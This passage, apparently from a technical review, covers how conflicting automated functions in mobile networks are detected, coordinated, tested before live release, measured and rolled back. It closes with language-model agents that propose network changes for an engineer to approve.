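| 02:00 | Detector clears the outage, the downtilt returns to 8° and the load balancer resets the boundary | 14 | 30 | 80 |
| 02:15 | Energy saver switches off the capacity cell again | 22 | 30 | 60 |

At 01:30, the coverage cell is busier than before the false alarm. The neighbour's raised beam interferes with users near the boundary, so they need more of the coverage cell's capacity for the same data. This pushes the coverage cell's load past the 25% threshold, which wakes the capacity cell.

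The cycle repeats every 75 minutes, although no equipment has failed and each function's log shows only successful actions. The capacity cell sleeps for only 45 minutes of each cycle, so the operator loses 40% of the cell's potential sleep time. People near the neighbour's mast lose about 8 dB of signal whenever the antenna tilts up, and phones near the boundary keep changing cells.

An operator can recognise the loop by plotting all the functions' changes on one timeline with the KPIs. If the loop is present, the downtilt keeps returning to the same two values, and the changes follow the functions' timers instead of the daily rise and fall of traffic. The operator can test whether a function is part of the loop by suspending it for a night, since the cycle should stop if it is.

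Software can search for such loops too. Brach del Prever and colleagues measure oscillation partly by the root mean square of successive differences, which is the square root of the average squared change between consecutive readings. A downtilt that falls from 8° to 3° in five one-degree steps scores 1, while one that jumps between 8° and 3° at every reading scores 5. In their experiments, the score rose with the severity of the conflict.

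The immediate remedy is to give the outage detector access to the energy-saving function's records. 3GPP's *4 Concepts and overview*, part of its energy-efficiency standard for 5G, specifies that a cell put to sleep to save energy is not an outage and should raise no alarm. This rule does not help detectors of silent outages, which work from traffic or phone reports and have to look up the cell's state separately. For 3G networks, 3GPP's *A.11 Monitoring of Energy Saving* calls for a separate count of downtime caused by energy saving, so that operators can subtract it from the total.

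*Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026) describes a network that notifies two xApps, one that switches cells off and one that steers traffic, when a cell has emptied and gone to sleep. A companion program makes switch-off less likely if cells switch on and off too often while too many users lack service.

#### When the outage is real

Even with shared records, automatic functions can still conflict when a cell really fails. In a four-cell example from ETSI, cell 1 fails while its neighbour, cell 2, is extending its coverage so that cell 4 can sleep. Outage compensation then requires cell 2 to extend into cell 1's area, while energy saving requires it to keep covering cell 4's. Coverage optimisation also detects falling KPIs around cell 1 and may propose a third setting for cell 2's antenna.

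ETSI considers this conflict hardly possible to prevent, since even the most stable cell can fail. The operator therefore needs rules for resolving it. For example, a sleeping cell must wake if the cell covering for it fails.

### Remedies and their costs

The table lists the main remedies from weakest to strongest and applies each to the false outage.

| Remedy | Effect on the night-time loop | Cost |
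|---|---|---|
| Separation in time or area | Compensation has to wait before it can change the neighbour's tilt | A real outage would have to wait too |
| Fixed priorities | Outage compensation outranks energy saving, so the capacity cell wakes and stays on | The false alarm costs a night's saving |
| Coordinator | It finds that the energy saver switched the cell off, and rejects the compensation | A short delay for every request, and every function must report its changes |
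| Joint objective | One calculation weighs the energy saved against service in all three cells | Someone has to model the combined effects and choose the weights |
| Learned coordination | The learner finds that tilting the neighbour in this situation brings no benefit | It needs many nights of data or trials, some of them harmful |

#### Separation and priorities

3GPP's *5.1 Requirements* includes an option to prohibit further changes to a parameter for a set time. This lets a function measure the effect of its change before another function interferes. But if four functions each need an hour, each gets only one turn every four hours. Functions can work at the same time if their changes affect different cells. Since changing an antenna's tilt also affects neighbouring cells, each function must reserve more cells than it adjusts.

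With fixed priorities, the operator ranks the functions in advance. In 3GPP's *TS 28.628 V15.1.0* (2019), an earlier version of the standard ETSI published, the operator can enter an ordered list of up to seven functions. The highest-ranked request goes ahead and the others wait. The coordinating software then checks the new state of the network and decides whether to resume or reject them. A low-ranked function in a busy area may rarely get to act, so the operator may see little benefit from paying for it.

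#### A coordinator that approves changes

A coordinator checks each change before it happens. Under the 3GPP standard, it works roughly as follows:

1. A function asks permission to change a parameter. It may state the old and new values, the goal, the cells affected ("impact area") and how long the parameter should stay untouched ("impact time").
2. The coordinator looks up which other functions could conflict with the request and checks the state of the cells concerned.
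3. It confirms, suspends or rejects the request, or sets a specific value itself.
4. The function reports the result.

Rules based on the state of a cell allow finer distinctions than a ranking. For example, if a cell is already covering for a sleeping cell when another fails, the coordinator checks whether it can cover for both, and withdraws its support from the sleeping cell only if it cannot. But these rules can favour whichever function acted first. In one of 3GPP's examples, the coordinator may refuse to let a cell compensate for an outage because coverage optimisation is already adjusting that cell. The standard allows operators to combine state rules with priorities, which would avoid putting routine tuning ahead of restoring lost service.

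Researchers recognised the need for coordination early. SOCRATES, a European project outlined in CORDIS's *Project description*, studied self-configuration, self-optimisation and self-healing together. Its researchers found that functions running at the same time could interfere with one another, and designed an architecture to coordinate them. A later European project, SEMAFOUR, made coordination part of a larger management system. SEMAFOUR's *Integrated SON Management* combines it with monitoring and diagnosis, decision support, and policy-based SON management, in which software translates the operator's goals into settings for each function.

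A goal such as "fewer dropped calls in the city centre" does not correspond to any one setting. Frenzel's doctoral thesis describes how staff had to translate such goals by configuring each SON function themselves. It proposes a system that uses the operator's KPI targets to configure the functions and resolve conflicts between them.

For networks with several suppliers, Nokia Bell Labs' *Coordination of SON Functions in Multi-vendor Small Cell Networks* (2017) presents a sample coordinator for three functions: assigning cell identities, adjusting coverage and controlling idle phones. Standards for newer automatic control loops were still being developed in October 2024, when Nokia's *pCR 28.867 Revise terminology on CCL conflicts* (2024) proposed consistent names for the types of conflict in a 3GPP study.

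#### One objective for several functions

Instead of choosing between requests, software can look for the settings with the best combined result. 3GPP provides a formula for scoring that result. For KPIs that should be low, such as failure rates, it is:

Score = Σ (target − result) × weight

For KPIs that should be high, the software subtracts the target from the result, rather than the result from the target. Suppose an operator wants both handover failures and load-related connection failures to be at most 2%. Plan A gives 3% handover failures and 1% connection failures, while plan B gives 1.5% handover failures and 4% connection failures. With both weights set to 1, A scores (2 − 3) + (2 − 1) = 0 and B scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so the software chooses A. If only the handover weight is raised to 3, A scores −2 and B scores −0.5, so the software chooses B.

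With equal weights, plan A wins even though it misses the handover target, so an operator that treats 2% as an absolute limit has to set that limit separately.

Learned coordination estimates the combined effects of automatic functions from experience. Moysen and Giupponi describe an early coordinator that used Q-learning to reduce uncertainty about which of two conflicting actions to allow. Liao and Bhattacharjee built modular agents for handover and load balancing, with separate but partly aligned rewards. A cell agent's reward is the average of the rewards for the agents at its boundaries, so an improvement at one boundary also counts for the cell. But a boundary agent is scored only on its own boundary and cell, so it can still gain from a change that does more harm elsewhere. During training, one type of agent learns while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. This worked in simulation,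 but Liao and Bhattacharjee do not prove that agents trained this way will always settle on stable behaviour.

### Conflict management in Open RAN

Open RAN makes coordination more urgent because an operator can install xApps and rApps from many developers. Recent research covers both deciding whether to install a program and handling conflicts once it is running.

#### Testing programs before installation

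PACIFISTA estimates how badly programs will conflict before the operator installs them together:

1. The developer provides a manifest, which lists the parameters the program can change and the measurements it needs.
2. The operator runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, under several traffic and radio conditions. Brach del Prever and colleagues collected at least 3,000 samples per xApp for each type of traffic.
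3. The software compares how two programs set parameters and what KPIs result. For each KPI, it calculates a distance between 0 and 1 from the area between the two distributions.
4. It averages the distances for the KPIs the operator cares about into a severity index.
5. It considers the programs in the operator's order of priority, and admits each one only if its severity with every program already admitted is within a set tolerance.

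For one pair of xApps, the distances were 0.29 for the amount of data waiting to be sent and 0.13 for speed, which gives a severity of 0.21. Running the second xApp alongside the first reduced speed by 16.4%. For a pair with a severity of 0.59, speed fell by 31.8%. A tolerance of 0.25 would admit the milder pair and block the other. It would also block two other xApps that could run with the first xApp at a tolerance of 0.5, so a strict limit can prevent the operator from running several useful programs.

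How severely two functions conflict depends on the conditions and on whose service is considered. A function that maximises speed and one that saves energy may behave alike when there is little traffic. In the pair of xApps with the milder conflict, the one that slowed ordinary data also gave delay-sensitive traffic 51% more capacity and cut its queued data by 84%.

The index measures how differently two programs behave, which doesn't fully capture how they interact. Two identical load balancers would have a severity of 0, but both might correct the same imbalance and overshoot. PACIFISTA could reveal this by testing several programs together and treating them as one, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Brach del Prever and colleagues leave the effects of programs acting at different times to future work.

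Later methods try to find links that the manifest does not show. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes two that use graph neural networks. One reconstructs these links between programs and the resources they affect. The other, GRAPHICA, predicts all three kinds of conflict and identifies the xApp responsible, even when examples of some kinds are rare.

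#### Deciding whether to intervene

Some conflicts end before an intervention could help. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) compares the expected benefit of each intervention with its drawbacks: computing, signalling, delay, instability and lost opportunities. The software intervenes if the benefit clearly outweighs the drawbacks, ignores the conflict if the benefit is clearly smaller, and otherwise waits for more data. It can postpone a decision only twice, for a total of 20 milliseconds.

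In simulations with four xApps, the software postponed 66.8% of conflicts, intervened in 19.8% and ignored 13.4%. Wadud and colleagues emphasise that its average net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening. Its benefit per conflict was lower, however, at 0.027 against 0.034, because it passed up many small gains. Intervening whenever the expected benefit exceeded the cost did best, at 0.047 per conflict. These scores depend on the researchers' own model of costs, so they do not show which rule would work best on a real network.

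A month later, the same group published *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026), which uses the uncertainty of a forecast to triage conflicts between xApps. The paper applies this method to a coverage xApp and an energy saver that request opposite changes in power. The software predicts the weakest RSRP in the cell and adds a margin for error. The margin is 3.36 dB, the 172nd smallest of 180 past errors, so it should cover about 95% of future errors if they resemble past ones.

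Suppose the operator requires a signal of at least −95 dBm, and the xApps request changes of +1 dB and −1 dB. The requests cancel out, so the predicted signal equals the current one.

| Weakest signal now | Decision | Change in power |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | Even a pessimistic forecast meets the limit, so allow both requests | +1 and −1 dB |
| −95 dBm | The forecast is inconclusive, so hold back the energy saver and check again | +1 dB |
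| −102 dBm | Even an optimistic forecast misses the limit, so block the energy saver | +1 dB |

If the forecast is still inconclusive after two delays, the software allows as much of the requested power cut as is acceptable under the pessimistic forecast. At −92.5 dBm, that is 14% of the requested 1 dB cut.

Wadud and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives in a simulation of 13 base stations and 117 phones:

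| Method | Data rate (Mbit/s) | Energy (J) | Decisions with signal below the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8 |
| Coverage always has priority | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5 |
| Confidence-aware method | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2 |

The plain priority rule achieved about 70% of the gain in data rate and 75% of the energy saving, so an operator with no coordination can gain a lot from a simple ranking. Even with the new method, the weakest signal was below the limit in more than half of the decisions. The statistical guarantee covers only the conflicts that the software leaves alone, about 5% of the total.

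The researchers also report 30% fewer interventions than under the priority rule, but they do not count delays, which still hold back the energy saver's requests. If delays are counted, the software changed 381 of 400 sets of requests in the run they examined, so the reduction was less than 5%.

### Who writes the priority order

In every method above, someone has to choose the ranking, the weights, the tolerance or the minimum signal. ETSI expects the ranking of handover optimisation and load balancing to follow the operator's policy and to vary with the situation. Handover optimisation can come first when the operator wants better coverage, and load balancing when it wants more capacity.

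Data can show what each choice would do, but not which result is preferable. Suppose cell 2 can either restore a signal to 40 people in a failed cell or keep download speeds high for 2,000 people in its own area. Ranking outages first protects emergency calls but slows downloads for many paying customers. An operator may reasonably reverse the order if the 40 people can still make calls through another network, but someone has to know that and take responsibility for the decision. Zhang and colleagues list reconciling competing objectives among the tasks where human oversight is still central.

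If the operator does not set an order of priority for the functions, 3GPP's standard allows the coordinator to retrieve each function's default priority. The suppliers' defaults then determine whose service suffers in a conflict, even though no one at the operator may have reviewed them. A written priority order should therefore name the person who approved it and list the places where it does not apply, such as hospitals.

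#### When suppliers do not disclose their goals

Suppliers may treat the goals of their software as trade secrets. A manifest like PACIFISTA's lists the parameters a program can change, which is enough to find direct conflicts, but it need not include what the program maximises. Sandbox tests can show how the program behaves in the conditions tested, though a new version may behave differently.

Operators who don't know the xApps' goals cannot use the strongest remedies, because nobody can suitably weight an unknown objective. Brach del Prever and colleagues also point out that xApps must be trained together to learn to cooperate, but suppliers may deliver them already trained. The operator can still separate the xApps, rank them or require them to get a coordinator's approval before acting. But if a request does not include its expected effect, the coordinator cannot distinguish a power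 reduction that saves 1% of a cell's energy from one that saves 20%.

Operators can deal with part of this in the purchase contract, which can require each program to report its changes, the cells they affect, how long they need and which KPIs they should improve. The contract can also require new conflict tests after every update. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) points out that running several xApps together does not guarantee that their conflicts will appear, so a trial without problems is weak evidence that programs are compatible.

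## Testing a learned controller before and after it goes live

Conflicts and other faults may not appear until a controller handles real traffic, so operators test it in stages, each putting more cells at risk. The early stages are cheap and safe, but they cannot show how the real network will respond to the controller's decisions.

### From old records to the whole network

*A Composition Framework for Change Management* (Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues, 2021) describes how AT&T introduces software upgrades and new settings. Engineers test a change in the laboratory and then on a small part of the live network, and operations teams decide whether to extend it to the rest. The table adds the stages that a learned controller needs and divides responsibility for them in the same way. A digital twin is a simulator that the operator keeps up to date with measurements from the real network.

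| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Poor decisions in situations the records cover | Effects of actions that nobody took | Engineering |
| Simulator or digital twin | Behaviour over many steps and in dangerous situations | Anything the model of the network leaves out | Engineering |
| Shadow mode (running in parallel without acting) | Late or missing inputs, forbidden proposals, disagreements with the present controller | What would have happened if the controller had acted | Engineering and operations |
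| Release to a few cells | Real effects on users and neighbouring cells | Problems with equipment or events that the trial did not include | Operations |
| Comparison with untouched cells | How much of a KPI's change the controller caused | Small effects, unless there are very many calls | Operations |
| Wider release or rollback | Problems that appear only at scale or in unusual cells | Performance after conditions change | Operations, at each step |

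When testing on past data, engineers should hold back the latest months instead of random days. Random selection puts neighbouring days in the training and test sets, which makes the task easier than predicting next month. Off-policy estimation can score decisions that the old controller rarely made, but not those it never made.

In a simulator, engineers can delete an hour of measurements, shut down three neighbouring sites or double the traffic, then check whether the controller stays within its limits. Someone also has to compare the simulator's predictions with measured KPIs and recalibrate it when the two diverge.

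In shadow mode, the new controller receives live data and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller stays in control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this before any live release in a safety-critical network. The best figures on its value come from outside telecoms. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a physical body. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Some faults depended on the timing of live data, so isolated tests could not reproduce them.

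Suppose a shadow controller proposes reducing an antenna's downtilt from 8° to 7°. The antenna stays at 8°, so the controller makes the same proposal every day. After a month, the log contains 30 identical proposals, and nobody can tell from them whether the controller would have stopped at 7° or continued to 3°.

#### Releasing to a few cells

Software companies call a small first release a "canary". *MANATEE* (Montebugnoli, Bonati and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that releases xApps this way. It sends a small share of the base stations' messages to the new version, raises the share in steps and returns to the old version if health checks fail. It can also compare two versions directly, with a delay of about six seconds when control passes from one to the other. On test networks, the platform added less than a millisecond of delay and handled up to 600 messages a second without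 errors. The switching worked in these tests, but the figures don't measure whether health checks would catch an xApp that runs without errors and still makes bad decisions.

Everyone in a cell gets the same beam, so an operator cannot apply a new antenna tilt to only 5% of the cell's users. It has to release the change to groups of cells large enough to include the neighbours it affects.

AT&T's records show that it ran about 160 live trials of software upgrades and 200 of configuration changes each year, each on hundreds of network nodes, most of them base stations. Operations teams approved only about one trial in ten for the whole network. Some of the others may have been early attempts at changes that later passed, since the figures count trials, not changes. The approved changes went to tens of thousands of nodes over about two months, and AT&T rolled back fewer than two of each type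 a year. Most of these changes did not involve learned controllers, but the record supports strict trials for learned controllers too.

Trials still miss problems, because a few hundred base stations cannot include every combination of equipment. AT&T's 4G network had 27 types of radio head and 13 types of carrier. In one case, download speeds rose on one frequency and fell on two others on the same day. An average over all frequencies could have hidden this. When a problem affects only one type of equipment, AT&T can stop the release for that type and continue it for the rest while the supplier prepares a fix.

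### How far published research has gone

Kabeer and colleagues examined how close research on network optimisation comes to live use. They searched four databases in June 2026, found 893 records and kept 72 journal studies published since 2022. They classified each study by the most realistic test it included.

| Most realistic test | Studies |
|---|---|
| Offline analysis of stored data | 45 |
| Replay or emulation | 7 |
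| Simulation or synthetic data | 11 |
| Physical experiment | 9 |
| Sustained live control | 0 |

To count as sustained live control, a system had to act repeatedly on a production network without a person making each change. The researchers also had to monitor the effect on service and document how they would recover or roll back. Seven of the nine physical experiments carried out an action on real equipment. Only four of the 72 studies measured a network KPI after an action, so there is much more evidence on how well models predict than on whether their decisions help.

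The review's main limitation is that it excludes conference papers, preprints and industry evidence, where operators and suppliers usually report live trials. It therefore omits Chroma's live trial, which AT&T's researchers presented at a conference, and Ericsson's accounts of tilt control in Spain and Switzerland. The review's count of zero means that no journal study in the sample documented sustained live control, although operators do run such systems. The search terms also favoured studies based on measurements, and one reviewer did most of the screening and classification.

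Kabeer and colleagues based a reporting checklist, EFOR (Evidence Fidelity and Operational Reporting), on the gaps they found. The last column shows how many studies met one sample requirement from each part of the checklist.

| Part of the checklist | What a study should report | Sample requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Source, place, period, access and exclusions | Source, context, period and scale | 58 of 72 |
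| Evaluation design | How the test data were separated, comparison methods, uncertainty | Separation by time or place | 4 of 72 |
| Evidence fidelity | Which results are measured and which simulated, and the calibration error | A check of calibration or transfer | 8 of 35 |
| Model and computing | Hardware, memory, delay and energy | Measurements of the model running its workload | 12 of 72 |
| Distributed coordination | Which devices took part in shared training, and which dropped out | Participation or dropout | 2 of 9 |
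| Deployment and live control | Duration, safeguards, rollback and recovery | A KPI measured after an action | 4 of 72 |

These counts are minimums, since a study may have done something without reporting it clearly. The checklist comes from the same 72 studies, and other reviewers have not yet tested whether they would apply it the same way. An operator can already use the last row when buying software by asking the supplier how long the controller ran, which KPIs the supplier measured afterwards and how often the supplier had to roll back.

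### Measuring what a change did

Suppose an operator gives a new handover controller to a group of cells, and the share of dropped calls there rises from 0.40% to 0.46%. The controller appears to have done harm. But in similar cells without it, the rate rose from 0.40% to 0.45% over the same days, perhaps because of a storm or a new phone model. The usual estimate subtracts one rise from the other:

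(0.46 − 0.40) − (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.01 percentage points

So the controller accounts for about one extra dropped call in 10,000, and the other five would have happened anyway.

Even this small effect may be due to chance. If each of the four percentages comes from 100,000 calls, the standard error of the result is about 0.04 points, four times the estimated effect. To reduce it to 0.005 points, the operator would need nearly seven million calls behind each percentage. The real requirement is higher, because this calculation treats calls as independent and one faulty cell can drop hundreds together. An operator that cannot collect that many calls can only conclude that the controller did no large harm.

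#### Choosing the comparison

Subtraction assumes that both groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points. AT&T's change-management system, CORNET, instead learns the ratio between the two groups from before the change. Suppose the test cells started at 0.60% and the control cells at 0.40%, a ratio of 1.5. If the control cells rise to 0.45%, subtraction predicts 0.65% for the test cells and the ratio predicts 0.675%. A measured rate of 0.67% would look like slight harm under subtraction and a slight improvement under the ratio, so engineers should choose the method before they see the result.

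The choice of control cells matters just as much. CORNET can select them automatically, for example by taking the nearest neighbours with the same hardware. Neighbours share the same weather and events, but a change to a cell's tilt or handover settings affects them too. If interference from the new controller caused 0.03 points of the control cells' rise in the first example, outside influences caused only 0.02 points, and the controller's effect was 0.04 points rather than 0.01. For changes to tilt or handover settings, similar cells further away make a better comparison.

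Engineers may choose the worst cells for a trial because those have the most to gain. Some of these cells would have recovered without any change, so the trial would overstate the controller's effect. Choosing test cells at random from a list of suitable ones avoids this.

AT&T's teams check between 100 and 400 KPIs in a trial. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 400 checks would produce about four false alarms for a change that did nothing. Teams can reduce this problem by choosing in advance the few KPIs that would justify stopping the release and treating the others as clues. In a test, CORNET's assessments matched the operations teams' labels for all 60 effects.

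The definition of a KPI can also change during a trial. New base station software may record dropped calls under a new cause code, and if nobody adds that code to the KPI formula, the drop rate appears to fall.

#### Veracity

A SON function may change the same cell many times a day, so its changes lack the clear "before" and "after" of a single change. *Quantifying the Service Performance Impact of Self-Organizing Network Actions* (Roy, Applegate and colleagues) describes Veracity, a tool that AT&T and Princeton University built in 2016 to measure the effects of these functions on a live network.

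A key performance indicator (KPI) can fall even when a change improves service overall. In one example, five people near a mast each get 10 Mbit/s, and five others have no service because a neighbouring cell has failed. The software tilts the antenna up to reach them. The first five now get 8 Mbit/s each and the others get 4, so the average speed among connected users falls from 10 to 6 Mbit/s while the number of people with service doubles.

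Veracity asks what the KPI should have been under the conditions at the time:

1. It takes past data on a cell and its neighbours, covering traffic load, handovers and radio conditions.
2. It learns how these conditions relate to each KPI, using straight lines whose slope can change at certain points.
3. After the SON function has acted, it enters the new conditions and calculates the expected KPI.
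4. It compares the expected and measured values with a statistical test that single extreme readings do not easily upset.

For example, Veracity might learn that speed stays at 20 Mbit/s up to 60% load and then falls by 0.25 Mbit/s for each extra percentage point. At 80% load, the expected speed is 15 Mbit/s. If the cell delivers 17 Mbit/s, Veracity counts an improvement of 2 Mbit/s, although users get 3 Mbit/s less than they did at low load.

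Roy and colleagues applied Veracity to two trials on 129 4G and 349 3G base stations, in which SON functions made hundreds of thousands of changes. They compared its results on eight KPIs with those of Litmus, an AT&T tool that uses control cells. The results matched on all eight KPIs in one trial and on five in the other. In one case where they differed, 4G download speed had stayed level while the quality of the radio channel had fallen. Litmus showed no effect, but Veracity showed an improvement because it had predicted that speeds would fall with the channel quality. The engineers agreed with Veracity's result.

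That verdict depends on what caused the poorer channel. Channel quality fell after the operator switched on the SON functions, so the functions may have caused the drop, for instance by bringing in more distant phones. Veracity would then count the harm they did as a difficult condition and rate them favourably for coping with it. Engineers can check this by comparing channel quality in these cells with that in control cells.

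The tool's accuracy is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports no false positives, but only for cells that the researchers had already selected for having no unusual readings. Depending on the KPI, these were between 34 and 69 of the initial 583 cells. The average error was below 1% for successful and completed calls but 7.8% for download speed, even when the researchers chose the best tuning for each cell afterwards.

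AT&T's field teams used Veracity at stadiums, where control cells are hard to find because no other place has the same crowd. At one match, fewer connection attempts succeeded after load balancing started. A tool that used only the KPI's history attributed the drop to the software, while Veracity attributed it to heavier traffic.

### Predicting the effect before a trial

A live test of new settings usually takes five to seven days, after which the operator extends the change or reverses it. *CIPAT* (Patel, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool meant to screen out harmful changes before that test. The tool first predicts whether a change will raise or lower each of 56 intermediate measurements, such as signal strength and the number of connections. It then generates 20,000 combinations of values consistent with those predictions, and a neural network estimates the download speed for each.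 If most of the estimates are below the current speed, the tool warns against the change.

They trained it on 260 days of data from four American markets and tested it on a separate 230-day period. It detected 70% to 85% of the harmful changes, depending on the market, and 78% to 86% of its warnings were correct. Warnings about settings that nobody had tried on similar cells were correct 76% to 95% of the time. A simpler model that predicted speed directly from settings did worse on most measures, although it detected more of the harmful changes in one market (88% compared with 74%).

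The test included only changes after which speed rose or fell by at least 10%. Many real changes affect speed much less, and warnings about those would count as mistakes, so the share of correct warnings would probably be lower in daily use. The tool also missed 15% to 30% of the harmful changes. It can shorten the list of candidates for a live trial but cannot replace the trial.

### When the model goes out of date

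A controller that passes every test can still get worse later if the relationship between its inputs and what it predicts changes, which machine-learning researchers call "concept drift". For example, a model trained on last year's traffic does not reflect a later shift to working from home.

In *LEAF*, Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) measured drift with researchers from the American operator Verizon. They used daily records from January 2018 to March 2022, covering up to 898 4G base stations in and around one large city. Their models forecast six KPIs 180 days ahead, the time the operator needs to plan and build extra capacity. Errors in forecasts of data volume jumped during the lockdown of April 2020, recovered later that year and rose again from March 2021. The errors followed the same pattern for every type of model they tried.

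One remedy is to retrain regularly on recent data. The table compares retraining on the latest 14 days of data each time with never retraining. Negative figures mean that retraining gave smaller errors.

| Retraining interval | Number of retrainings | Change in error, data volume (%) | Change in error, dropped calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 169 | −40.3 | +47.8 |
| 30 days | 39 | −30.7 | −0.8 |
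| 90 days | 13 | −16.8 | +7.9 |
| 365 days | 3 | −2.3 | −6.0 |

Weekly retraining gave the best forecasts of data volume, but it made forecasts of dropped calls much worse than not retraining. Dropped calls come in bursts, so data from the latest two weeks may not predict later drops well. An operator therefore needs a separate retraining policy for each KPI.

LEAF retrains only when a statistical test shows that the pattern of errors has changed. It then finds the inputs most closely related to the errors and the range of values where the errors are largest. In early 2022, for example, most of the largest errors came from suburban base stations, where people's movements had changed after the winter holidays. LEAF discards some of the old training examples, adds more from the range with the largest errors and retrains.

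In a fixed set of 412 base stations, LEAF reduced retraining most for dropped calls. It retrained nine times, 76.9% less often than a monthly schedule, which retrained 39 times. Its error was 3.6% lower than without retraining, while the monthly schedule's was 2.4% higher. For data volume, LEAF retrained 28 times, only 28% less often than the monthly schedule, but the error fell by 32.7%. LEAF's advantage is less clear in the full set of up to 898 base stations. Retraining on the latest data whenever the test detected drift cut the error for dropped calls by 6.8%, compared with 1.3% for the standard version of LEAF. A version with more groups of inputs cut it by 7.2%, but the researchers picked the best number of groups after seeing the results.

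These were forecasts for planners. A live controller has another source of drift because its own actions change the data. After it re-tilts a district's antennas, phones there report different signals from those in its training records.

*Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) notes that drift may also affect only a few cells or one travel corridor while traffic over the whole network looks stable, so operators should track errors by area. Its method corrects forecasts using their recent errors, without retraining the model. For example, if forecasts for a cell have been five points too low all morning, the software can raise the next one. *ADORN* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide when retraining is worth the computation, and treats a forecast error above 25% as a sign of drift.

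A retrained model is a new controller and needs testing again. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic keeps shifting while the operator compares the old and new models, and that the new model may have learned from the disturbance that prompted the retraining. The operator should run both models over the same days on similar cells, because comparing this month with last month would mix the model's effect with the change in traffic. It should also keep the baseline policy available, since the old model may suit the new conditions no better than the retrained one.

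### Rolling back

Restoring the old settings sounds simple, but the operator has to prepare for it before the change. AT&T's standard procedure includes a snapshot of the configuration. For a learned controller, the operator should save:

- the previous value of every setting the controller may change, including those that depend on it
- the versions of the controller, its model and its limits, with a copy of what it had learned if it keeps learning on the live network
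- the neighbouring cells' settings, and a list of the other SON functions that were active
- the KPIs of the test and control cells before the change.

The operator has to stop the controller before restoring the settings, or the controller may repeat its changes. Returning to an older version of an xApp does not by itself undo the settings the newer version wrote. Restoring a whole snapshot can also erase repairs that engineers made after it was taken. The software should therefore restore only what the controller changed and report any setting that someone else has altered since.

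The order in which software changes settings also matters. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents for network operations, warns that a change can be correct once complete but unsafe while the software is applying it. Suppose load balancing has set the handover offset from cell A to cell B at −3 dB and the offset from B to A at 9 dB, and the operator wants both back at 3 dB. If the software lowers the B-to-A offset first, the offsets briefly add up to 0 dB, and the network can hand phones at the boundary back and forth between the cells. If it raises the A-to-B offset first, the sum never falls below 6 dB.

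#### What triggers it

CORNET checks for severe damage within minutes and for subtler damage over several days. An operator could let software roll back a change at once if a cell stops carrying traffic or its drop rate doubles compared with the control cells. A rise of 0.05 points in the drop rate over three days is better left to engineers, who can look for other causes. They may pause the release, correct the fault or restore the old settings. Mahimkar and colleagues leave decisions about very subtle damage to people because fully automatic decisions could stop good changes over false alarms.

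The survey of AI agents recommends that engineers define the limits, the measurements that show a breach, the action that follows and the time allowed for it before they run a test. They can then breach a limit on purpose in a test network and time the response. They should also check that they can still reach the equipment when something goes wrong. During upgrades of AT&T's virtual routers, some installations failed because a remote connection was lost, and staff had to deal with them by hand. The company's researchers concluded that such equipment needs a second, independent means of access.

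#### What it cannot undo

Rollback restores a cell's settings but cannot undo the harm caused by a dropped call. If a controller cuts off an emergency call at 02:10 and the software restores the cell at 02:15, the KPI recovers, but the caller may already have come to harm. Rollback therefore cannot replace fixed limits on cells that provide the only coverage.

Other functions may also have reacted to the new tilt. If a neighbouring cell has changed its handover offsets to suit it, those offsets will be wrong once the old tilt returns, and the two cells may need several days to settle.

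The records of the failed trial also remain. Unless engineers mark the data from those days, the next model may learn from it as if it showed normal operation.

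## Language-model agents that propose and make network changes

A large language model can use text that earlier SON functions could not, such as error logs, repair tickets, suppliers' manuals and 3GPP specifications. A tilt controller, for example, works from a fixed set of numbers and chooses from a short list of actions. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are programs that search logs, read a cell's settings or open a repair ticket. The model picks a tool and uses the result to choose the next step. It can finish by drafting changes for several systems at once.

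An operator can also give an agent a goal, or intent, in ordinary words. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of an intent into five stages: recording the requirement, translating it into settings, resolving conflicts with other demands, applying the settings and monitoring the result. If an operator asks for "smooth video calls around the stadium on Saturday evening", the agent has to work out details that the request doesn't specify, such as which cells it covers, what data rate counts as smooth and whether energy saving should pause there.

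### Why agents suit slow decisions

A language model often needs hundreds of milliseconds to produce an answer, while a base station decides every millisecond which phone transmits next. An agent therefore fits best in the non-real-time controller, where decisions can take seconds or hours. Zhang and colleagues prefer conventional controllers or compact learned policies for fast control because engineers can bound their timing and stability.

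Even in slower tasks, the language-model agent does not have to do everything. According to Ameur and colleagues, models trained on time series typically detect the anomaly in an automatic repair, and the language model is most useful for planning the fix, which may take several steps.

### The Net Analyzer rApp

Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*, built an agent of this kind and tested it on real 5G equipment. It works as follows:

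1. **Event.** The base stations report handovers. A queue collects the reports and passes them on in batches, so that a sudden burst does not overwhelm the model.
2. **First assessment.** The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges whether the batch looks normal. If it does, the cycle ends.
3. **Logs.** If not, the agent requests the relevant handover logs to confirm the anomaly.
4. **Configuration.** It reads the handover settings of the cells involved.
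5. **Proposal.** It explains the suspected cause to an engineer and recommends as small a change as possible.
6. **Approval.** It waits for the engineer to approve or reject the change.
7. **Action.** Separate software writes the new settings, because the model itself has no access to the base stations.
8. **Verification.** The design calls for the cycle to end with a verified final state.

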